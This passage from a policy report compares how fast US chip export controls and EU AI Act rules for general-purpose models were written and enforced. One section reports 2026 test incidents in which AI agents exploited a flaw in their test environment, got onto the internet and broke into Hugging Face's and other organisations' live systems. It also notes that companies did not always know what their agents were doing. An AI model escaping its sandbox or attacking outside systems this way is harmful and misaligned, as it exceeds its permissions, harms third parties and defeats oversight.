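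BIS used letters of this kind before it had a general rule on AI chips. Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it on 26 August 2022 that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send the A100 and its forthcoming successor, the H100, to China or Russia. Its rival AMD reported a similar demand. BIS did not publish the letters. Its announcement of the general rule six weeks after Nvidia was informed, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), mentioned only "company-specific restrictions placed in recent months".

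Letters worked because so few companies designed such chips. Two of them covered most of the market, and BIS then had time to write a rule for everyone else. A government that wanted to stop fraudsters using chatbots would not know whom to write to, although it could write to the companies that run the chatbots. (The US government did use export law against an AI model in 2026.)

### What counted as an advanced chip

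Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because the chips in a training cluster constantly pass results to each other.

The other threshold was a score of 4,800 for calculating power:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

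The number of bits is the length of the numbers the chip processes. A chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts different chips on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. By Nvidia's published figures, the A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, which is exactly the other threshold.

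BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for most applications to send such chips to China, which means it refuses them unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve.

### How Nvidia designed around the rule

In November 2022, about a month after the rule, Nvidia announced a version of the A100 for China called the A800. It calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The rule required a licence only for chips that reached both thresholds, so the A800 did not need one. In early 2023, Nvidia also slowed the newer H100's data exchange from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the H800.

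| Chip | Score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Needed a licence for China under the October 2022 rule? | Under the October 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No (went on sale later) | No |

Slower data exchange is a nuisance in training, but engineers can work around much of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, the model that made it known abroad at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800 when it came out, and by the table's measure it had three times the computing power of the A100, which BIS had restricted.

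BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, it replaced the data exchange criterion with "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Under the new rule, any data centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. A chip with a score of only 1,600 also needed one if its density was at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop companies from splitting a powerful chip into several smaller ones. BIS also extended the licensing requirement to more than forty countries, because chips were reaching China through other places.

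The revision came 375 days after the original rule and about eleven months after the A800. It was due to take effect on 17 November, but Nvidia told investors that the government had ordered the company on 23 October to comply immediately.

BIS could legally have removed the data-exchange threshold as soon as Nvidia announced the A800, but it waited a year. BIS says that in the meantime it was working with its technical advisory committees on new thresholds and reading the comments on the old ones. In effect, it held its consultation after issuing the rule, rather than before as other agencies do, and for most of a year Chinese companies could buy chips nearly as good as the best in the world.

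Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It calculates much more slowly than the H100 and has a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The 2023 rule also required exporters to notify BIS about chips somewhat below the main thresholds, but for a chip of the H20's density this requirement began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025).

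Nvidia broke no law with any of these chips, and BIS may have accepted some workarounds like these in exchange for a clear rule. A vague rule against "chips useful for advanced AI" would have been harder to design around, but exporters would not have known what they could sell. When a rule sets a published number, engineers can redesign a product around it in about the time officials take to agree on a new one.

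### Rules that lasted weeks or months

The Biden administration's last large chip rule had no practical effect. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) sets out the main terms. BIS would normally approve licences for many countries up to a national cap and refuse them for China and similar destinations, but eighteen allies could import chips freely. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

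Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, eighteen months later. It had no need to hurry, because the instruction not to enforce the rule had already had the same effect.

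In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion of inventory, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would also lose $15 billion in sales. In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licences. BusinessLIVE reports that the administration described the reversal as part of negotiations with China over rare earth magnets, which many industries need and China had been withholding.

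Trade talks also led BIS to suspend its affiliates rule for a year, as Ulrika Swanson, a trade lawyer, describes in Swanson (2025), *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. The rule, issued in September 2025, targeted companies on the Entity List that bought through subsidiaries. It placed any company at least half owned by listed firms under the same restrictions as its owners.

| Measure | Start | Reversal | Time between them |
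|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | 13 January 2025 | Non-enforcement announced in May 2025 | Four months |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Sales allowed again in July 2025 | Three months |
| Affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 | Six weeks |
| Presumption of denial for chips like the H200 | October 2022 | President's announcement in December 2025 | Just over three years |

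The biggest reversal concerned the H200. The chip is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the 2022 and 2023 rules both covered it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then changed the licensing policy. It took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published, again without prior public comment.

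BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory below a certain speed. An exporter had to certify that American customers would not have to wait longer for chips, and that it would ship no more than half as many of the product to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use them remotely. In October 2022, BIS would probably have refused a license for a chip with a score of 4,800. Just over three years later, an exporter that met these conditions could get case-by-case review for chips with scores more than four times as high.

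BIS does not normally publish its licensing decisions. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to release some of them. According to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), companies had asked to sell about 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers since December 2025, and BIS had approved 879,868, roughly a quarter. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

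Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May 2026, the date of the records. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since said that it has stopped sending H200s to China. So the approvals show how far American policy moved, but they are a poor measure of how much computing power China gained. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, regulators in Beijing considered limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese chips, which may partly explain why so few shipped.

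### Enforcement took much longer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write a rule in weeks, but it needs people to process licences and catch smugglers. Its budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024 had to cover export controls on all products and countries. In 2023 it took an average of 38 days to answer a licence application. By the summer of 2025, officials were describing the worst delays in more than thirty years, with experienced staff retiring and important posts vacant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export license backlog*.

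A shortage of staff delays honest exporters but helps smugglers. Exporters may not ship while their licence applications are pending, so a backlog acts as a temporary ban that nobody decided on. This happened with Nvidia's H20 chip, for which no licences had been issued two weeks after the company said it had been promised them. Smugglers don't apply for licences, and a shortage means fewer people are looking for them.

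Estimates of smuggling vary widely because nobody can count it directly. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of banned chips had reached China through the black market, a figure that Republic World's *Trump's Approval of Nvidia's Advanced AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) repeats. The newspaper worked from sales contracts, company filings and interviews, which would miss any deal that left no trace. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Criminal cases give firmer but much smaller numbers, which are minimums because prosecutors find only some of the smugglers. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network trafficking more than $160 million of Nvidia chips.

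The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to Bloomberg's review of trade records, cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The purchases alone don't show that any of the equipment went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

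BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after Commerce officials opened an inquiry, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, seventeen months before the listing.

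The listing also came less than four weeks after The New York Times reported that American officials believed that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denies this. The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than new evidence about the chips, and the Treasury Secretary said his department had wanted the listing for months. Investigators need time to collect proof, but the government can add a company to the Entity List based only on a risk that it will divert goods, a much lower standard than a criminal court's.

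The listing may not add much. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, complained that BIS left out the designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan but already need a licence under other rules, so the omission probably matters mainly for weaker chips.

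### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia, and use it over the internet. BIS had advised for years that its rules did not cover such rentals because the provider ships nothing to the user.

In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting chips to such an entity. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were by then becoming some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. When BIS gave up the diffusion rule in May 2025, it also said it would not enforce limits on models that would have restricted such rentals. It warned only that training models for Chinese companies might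 be a sign of military use.

BIS finally addressed rental in an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of computing power, on the same kind of score used for single chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s. Operators that already serve such customers have ninety days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

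Three years passed between the rule that left rental unclear and the rule that settled the question. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule had banned rental all along. Even if that is right, BIS left the ban unenforced for those three years.

Officials disagreed, although neither a legislature nor a court was holding BIS back. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it doubted that it already had that power. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

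Companies reacted within days. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips. Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese customers because the rule also tightened controls on chips that Chinese companies design but have made abroad. These are early signs of compliance, but it is too soon to know whether Moonshot and others will find computing power elsewhere.

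### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

The best evidence that the controls limited China's access to computing power comes from what Chinese companies have said and tried to buy. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. American suppliers asked for permission to send 3.4 million chips to China in about six months, and they would hardly have done so if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. Chinese companies would also have had little reason to pay smugglers or rent computers in Malaysia if they could have bought the same chips at home. At the least, the controls made computing power more expensive and less convenient.

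The request for 3.4 million chips is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, and few of the approved chips reached China. Some of the demand may have come from fear that exports would be blocked again.

The opposing case is that the controls may cost American companies billions without holding Chinese developers back by much, if they allow the H800 and then the H20, and smugglers and foreign data centres supply much of the rest. DeepSeek used H800s, which the 2022 rule did not cover, to train a model good enough to alarm American investors. The controls may also have helped China's own chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies worked harder on their own AI chips after the first bans, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C had become serviceable for commercial use, though still behind Nvidia's chips. American officials apparently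 came to share this worry, and they allowed the H200 partly to keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia.

Both cases could be partly right, because they are about different things. A developer can train one excellent model with a few thousand chips and clever engineering, but needs far more chips to try many ideas at once and to serve hundreds of millions of users. Controls that make chips scarce would limit experiments and services more than the quality of the best model, which is what people usually compare. The effect of the bans on Huawei is also hard to separate from that of Chinese government policy, since the government wanted to replace foreign chips well before 2022.

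Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The controls probably slowed it somewhat, mostly by limiting computing power, and the gaps described above probably reduced the effect. The gaps also make it difficult to judge chip controls in general. If Chinese developers did well with H800s, the first threshold was badly chosen, and a rule that covered the H800 from the start might have had a much larger effect.

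### Speed in both directions

BIS can write and repeal rules quickly because no legislature has to vote, no public consultation has to come first and courts have little say. In 2025 the administration dropped or suspended restrictions three times, after four months, three months and six weeks, and two of those reversals were connected to trade talks. Even if each reversal was wise, nobody can rely on a protection that a president can give up in exchange for supplies of magnets. The uncertainty also gives Chinese firms a good reason to invest in Huawei's chips even when Nvidia's are on sale, because they might lose access to Nvidia's at any time.

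BIS was slow to revise its chip controls, although the law would have let it make each change in a day. It took most of a year to respond to the A800, more than a year to restrict the H20 and three years to deal with chip rental. The delays came from technical uncertainty, lobbying and disagreement inside the government. Faster procedures, which some people propose as the cure for the pacing problem, would reduce only procedural delay, and for chips that was already close to zero.

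Congress is now considering legislation to prevent chip restrictions from being repealed quickly. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 the next month, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. According to Lau and colleagues, the updated text would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Lawmakers want to attach it to the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, perhaps with the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which would ban sales of the most important chipmaking equipment. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both support adding chip restrictions, but lawmakers were still circulating drafts at the beginning of December 2026.

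The Overwatch Act has been before Congress for a year, while companies had to comply with BIS's rule on remote access three days after its release. A statute would take longer to make, but it would stop a president from lifting the ban as part of a trade deal. It might also stop BIS from correcting a threshold when a company designs a chip to fall just below it, as happened with the A800, unless Congress writes the ban into law and lets the agency set the thresholds.

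## How quickly did the EU write and enforce rules for general-purpose models?

The EU's duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. China's Interim Measures began to bind providers 258 days after that release, so the EU took nearly four times as long. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. But the EU's legislators had agreed on the main points about a year after ChatGPT came out, and they chose much of the later delay.

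### From uses to models

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. This approach suits a system with one purpose, but a language model has many uses, from screening job applicants to writing poems. The draft did not say what the developer of such a model had to do.

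Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) attributes the omission to the Commission's failure to anticipate the rise of large language models. But GPT-3 was already ten months old at the time. Doezema and Frahm blame the omission partly on lobbying by technology companies, and the two explanations could both be right.

To become law, the draft needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote. The Council approved its version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. That version already had a short section on general-purpose AI, which was not a response to ChatGPT because national diplomats had settled the text in November, before the release. Some of the high-risk requirements would have applied to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes. The Commission would set out how in a later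 act.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It wanted developers of "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls general-purpose models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. This was the first EU text with detailed duties for foundation models, and it came six and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

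The final negotiations nearly removed these duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 8 December, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. Formal votes and legal editing took until the following summer.

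| Date | Step | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | 19 months before |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | 6 days |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 6 months |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators announce a deal | 12 months |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 20 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 32 months |
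| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 44 months |

In December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, Parliament and the member states agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft had ignored. They could move this quickly because they only had to add a chapter to an AI bill that was already before them. If the Commission had started from nothing in December 2022, it would first have had to assess the likely effects and write a proposal. The European election in June 2024 also gave the negotiators a deadline.

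A pessimist would measure the EU's response time up to August 2026, because nobody could fine a provider for breaking the duties until then. By that point, developers had replaced the models of 2022 several times. The duties do not yet cover every model, since providers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

More than half of the 44 months came after the law was finished. Legislators gave companies a year to prepare and barred the Commission from punishing them for another year after that. Chinese companies had 36 days to prepare for the Interim Measures, and American exporters had 14 days for the first chip controls. With shorter waiting periods in the same law, the EU could have had enforceable rules in 2024 or 2025, although the new AI Office would have had few staff to apply them.

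### What the Act requires of providers

Article 53 sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

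Systemic risk means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI among its examples. All but loss of control could result from people misusing an AI that follows their instructions. One scam letter to a pensioner would not count because the harm is too small, but automated fraud on a very large scale might.

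Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how far a risk must be reduced. Legislators left those questions to a code of practice, which let them agree on the law sooner but made it slower to apply.

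### The computing threshold

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand Nvidia A100 chips, working at 40% of their top speed, would take about three months to do 10^25 of them.

Engineers estimate the total for a typical language model with a simple formula:

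training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate the adjustments. By this estimate, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. It took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

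One objection to the threshold is that developers can make a model more capable without using more computing power to train it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. By the formula, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 was by most measures at least as capable as the original GPT-4, which outside researchers estimate took about twice the threshold to train. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or let a model use more computing power on each answer, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

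The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more developers will train models that exceed 10^25 operations but are well behind the best, and the AI Office will have to spend time on them. For misuse, however, models below the threshold are the greater worry, because a criminal may prefer a fairly capable model that he can download and alter to a better one that a company monitors.

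Defenders of the Act reply that the threshold is only a presumption. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the Act assesses these models on their capabilities, sophistication and potential impact. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing one. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt such a decision by alerting the AI Office.

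The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under powers the legislators have given it. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but do not have to negotiate its text. A 2023 Verfassungsblog article recommended delegated acts as a way for the EU to regulate faster, though its example was the list of high-risk uses. It also noted that democratic legitimacy suffers when elected politicians no longer have to actively approve a change.

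There is no sign that the Commission has used this power. The threshold apparently still stood at 10^25 in early December 2026, three years after the negotiators agreed on it. BIS, by contrast, replaced its own badly chosen chip threshold after 375 days. The power to amend a threshold quickly is of little use if officials don't exercise it, though the Commission may see no need to hurry because the leading developers' best models are probably well above the current one.

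### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail that the Act leaves out. The AI Office started the drafting on 30 September 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, to lead it. Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, commented on successive drafts. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties applied.

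The drafting took 283 days, so the EU spent longer on the details of two articles than China did on its entire regulation. Some of that time went into making the rules more precise. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter specifies what a risk assessment should contain for providers of the most capable models, when they should bring in outside evaluators and how many days they have to report an incident. The Interim Measures have no comparable provisions on dangerous capabilities.

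Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can demonstrate compliance by following it, while those that don't must show that they meet the same legal duties in some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot on X, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

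Most of the leading American developers therefore accepted the safety chapter before anyone could fine them, perhaps because they were already doing much of what it requires. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had put much of what the head of Anthropic wanted into law a year before he called for outside evaluators in September 2026. The EU was ahead of that debate despite its slow start. But a rule that companies support is easier to pass, and is weaker evidence that a government can make them do something they dislike.

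### A year of duties without penalties

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers had legal duties, but the Commission could not fine them or order them to do anything. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the Scientific Panel's alerts during this period. The AI Office also held "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discussed risk assessments with providers and suggested improvements. The Commission now has formal powers but still describes these talks as its first choice.

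The results of that year were mixed. Most of the relevant providers signed the Code and gave the AI Office information about their models. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none. Publishing the summary is one of the simplest duties in the Act, since a company only has to fill in a form. Some companies may have kept theirs vague because details could help copyright holders sue them.

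Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to a model under Article 92 and evaluate it. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn. Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

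### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained its powers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, from the weekend of 29 August. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions this post.

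In its requests, the Commission required more than thirty companies to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these companies had not published the form on training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Monitoring bears directly on misuse, because a provider that doesn't do it has little chance of noticing when someone uses its model for fraud.

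The AI Office headed the letters "Simple request for information". Euractiv writes that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering, but Mondaq reads Article 101 as allowing fines for ignoring the first one. Companies seem to be cooperating. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in November that the largest companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers.

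### Agents that left their test environments

The AI Office faced an unusually hard first case in summer 2026. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent found an unknown flaw in the test environment on 9 July, used it to get onto the internet, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ECO reports that more than 700 agents joined in. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

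The companies had told the agents to attack targets inside a test, but the agents attacked real organisations outside it. The first big challenge for the EU's rules therefore concerns AI that did not do as its operator wanted, rather than misuse as this report uses the term. It is still some evidence of how quickly the EU can respond to a sudden danger, because the same office would have to act if criminals used a model for a large cyberattack.

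The initial response looked slow to outsiders. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complaining in late July that "Europe’s response to it has been silence". The Commission could not yet compel anyone to answer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, says that the two had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. The European Commission records that the Scientific Panel had also held a special meeting on 9 October about the loss of control over models.

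The August requests seem to have dealt mostly with the companies' general practices, although the press described them as part of an investigation into the intrusions. ECO reports that on 6 November, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face began, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. It asked how many had happened and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

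Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. Without that requirement, they might not have done so. But she said the Commission had no overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. A reporting deadline also doesn't help when a company hasn't noticed an incident, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

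The dispute over whether the Act applies at all could matter more than the delay. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Several lawyers conclude that it does not cover incidents in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different answer from a Commission official. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules to the test itself, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

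The Act's text partly supports each side. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, which favours the lawyers. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the development of models as well as from their sale and use, and an attack on a working company is hard to describe as a closed test. The exemption is also weaker for any model already on sale when the incident happened. No court has decided the question, and one may not do so until a company is fined and appeals.

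If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could supervise a model from the day of its release but might have no authority over it in the months before, when the developer is running its most powerful system and knows least about it. Legislators included the exemption to let researchers experiment without paperwork. They agreed on it in 2023, before agents could break into other companies' systems from inside a test, so the Collingridge dilemma explains this gap better than slowness does.

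By 4 December 2026 the Commission had apparently not fined any provider of a general-purpose model, ordered one to change anything, or formally found an infringement. Uuk's overview of late November mentions only requests for information. It also describes an open letter from groups that were still urging EU leaders to follow up those requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The groups also want the EU to check what providers say about their own models, because the most demanding duties rely largely on self-declarations.

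Four months without a fine is not slow by EU standards. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, in December 2023 and imposed the first fine two years later. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. But the Commission faces political pressure against firm enforcement. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened retaliation. A large fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably provoke a similar reaction.

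### The Omnibus and the high-risk rules

While the rules for general-purpose models were taking effect, the EU postponed duties for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that it had started with. Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved this date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

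The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the original deadline. The AI Act had taken more than three years to go through the same institutions, so their procedures do not have to be slow. But changing a few dates is easier than writing a new law, and it helps when industry wants the change and a deadline is close.

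The main reason for the delay was that the high-risk rules depended on technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, the standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the authorities that were supposed to supervise them. The Commission had also presented the Omnibus as a way to cut costs and help European firms compete. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

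The rules for general-purpose models needed less preparation than the high-risk rules. A single office in Brussels enforces them, and the Code was finished just before they applied. They also affected a small number of companies, most of which had already promised to follow the Code, while the high-risk rules would have reached employers, banks, hospitals and police forces in 27 countries. This suggests that a rule is more likely to last if the people and documents needed to apply it are ready when it takes effect. But the two sets of rules differ in other ways, and the July incidents would have made it awkward to weaken supervision of the most capable models then.

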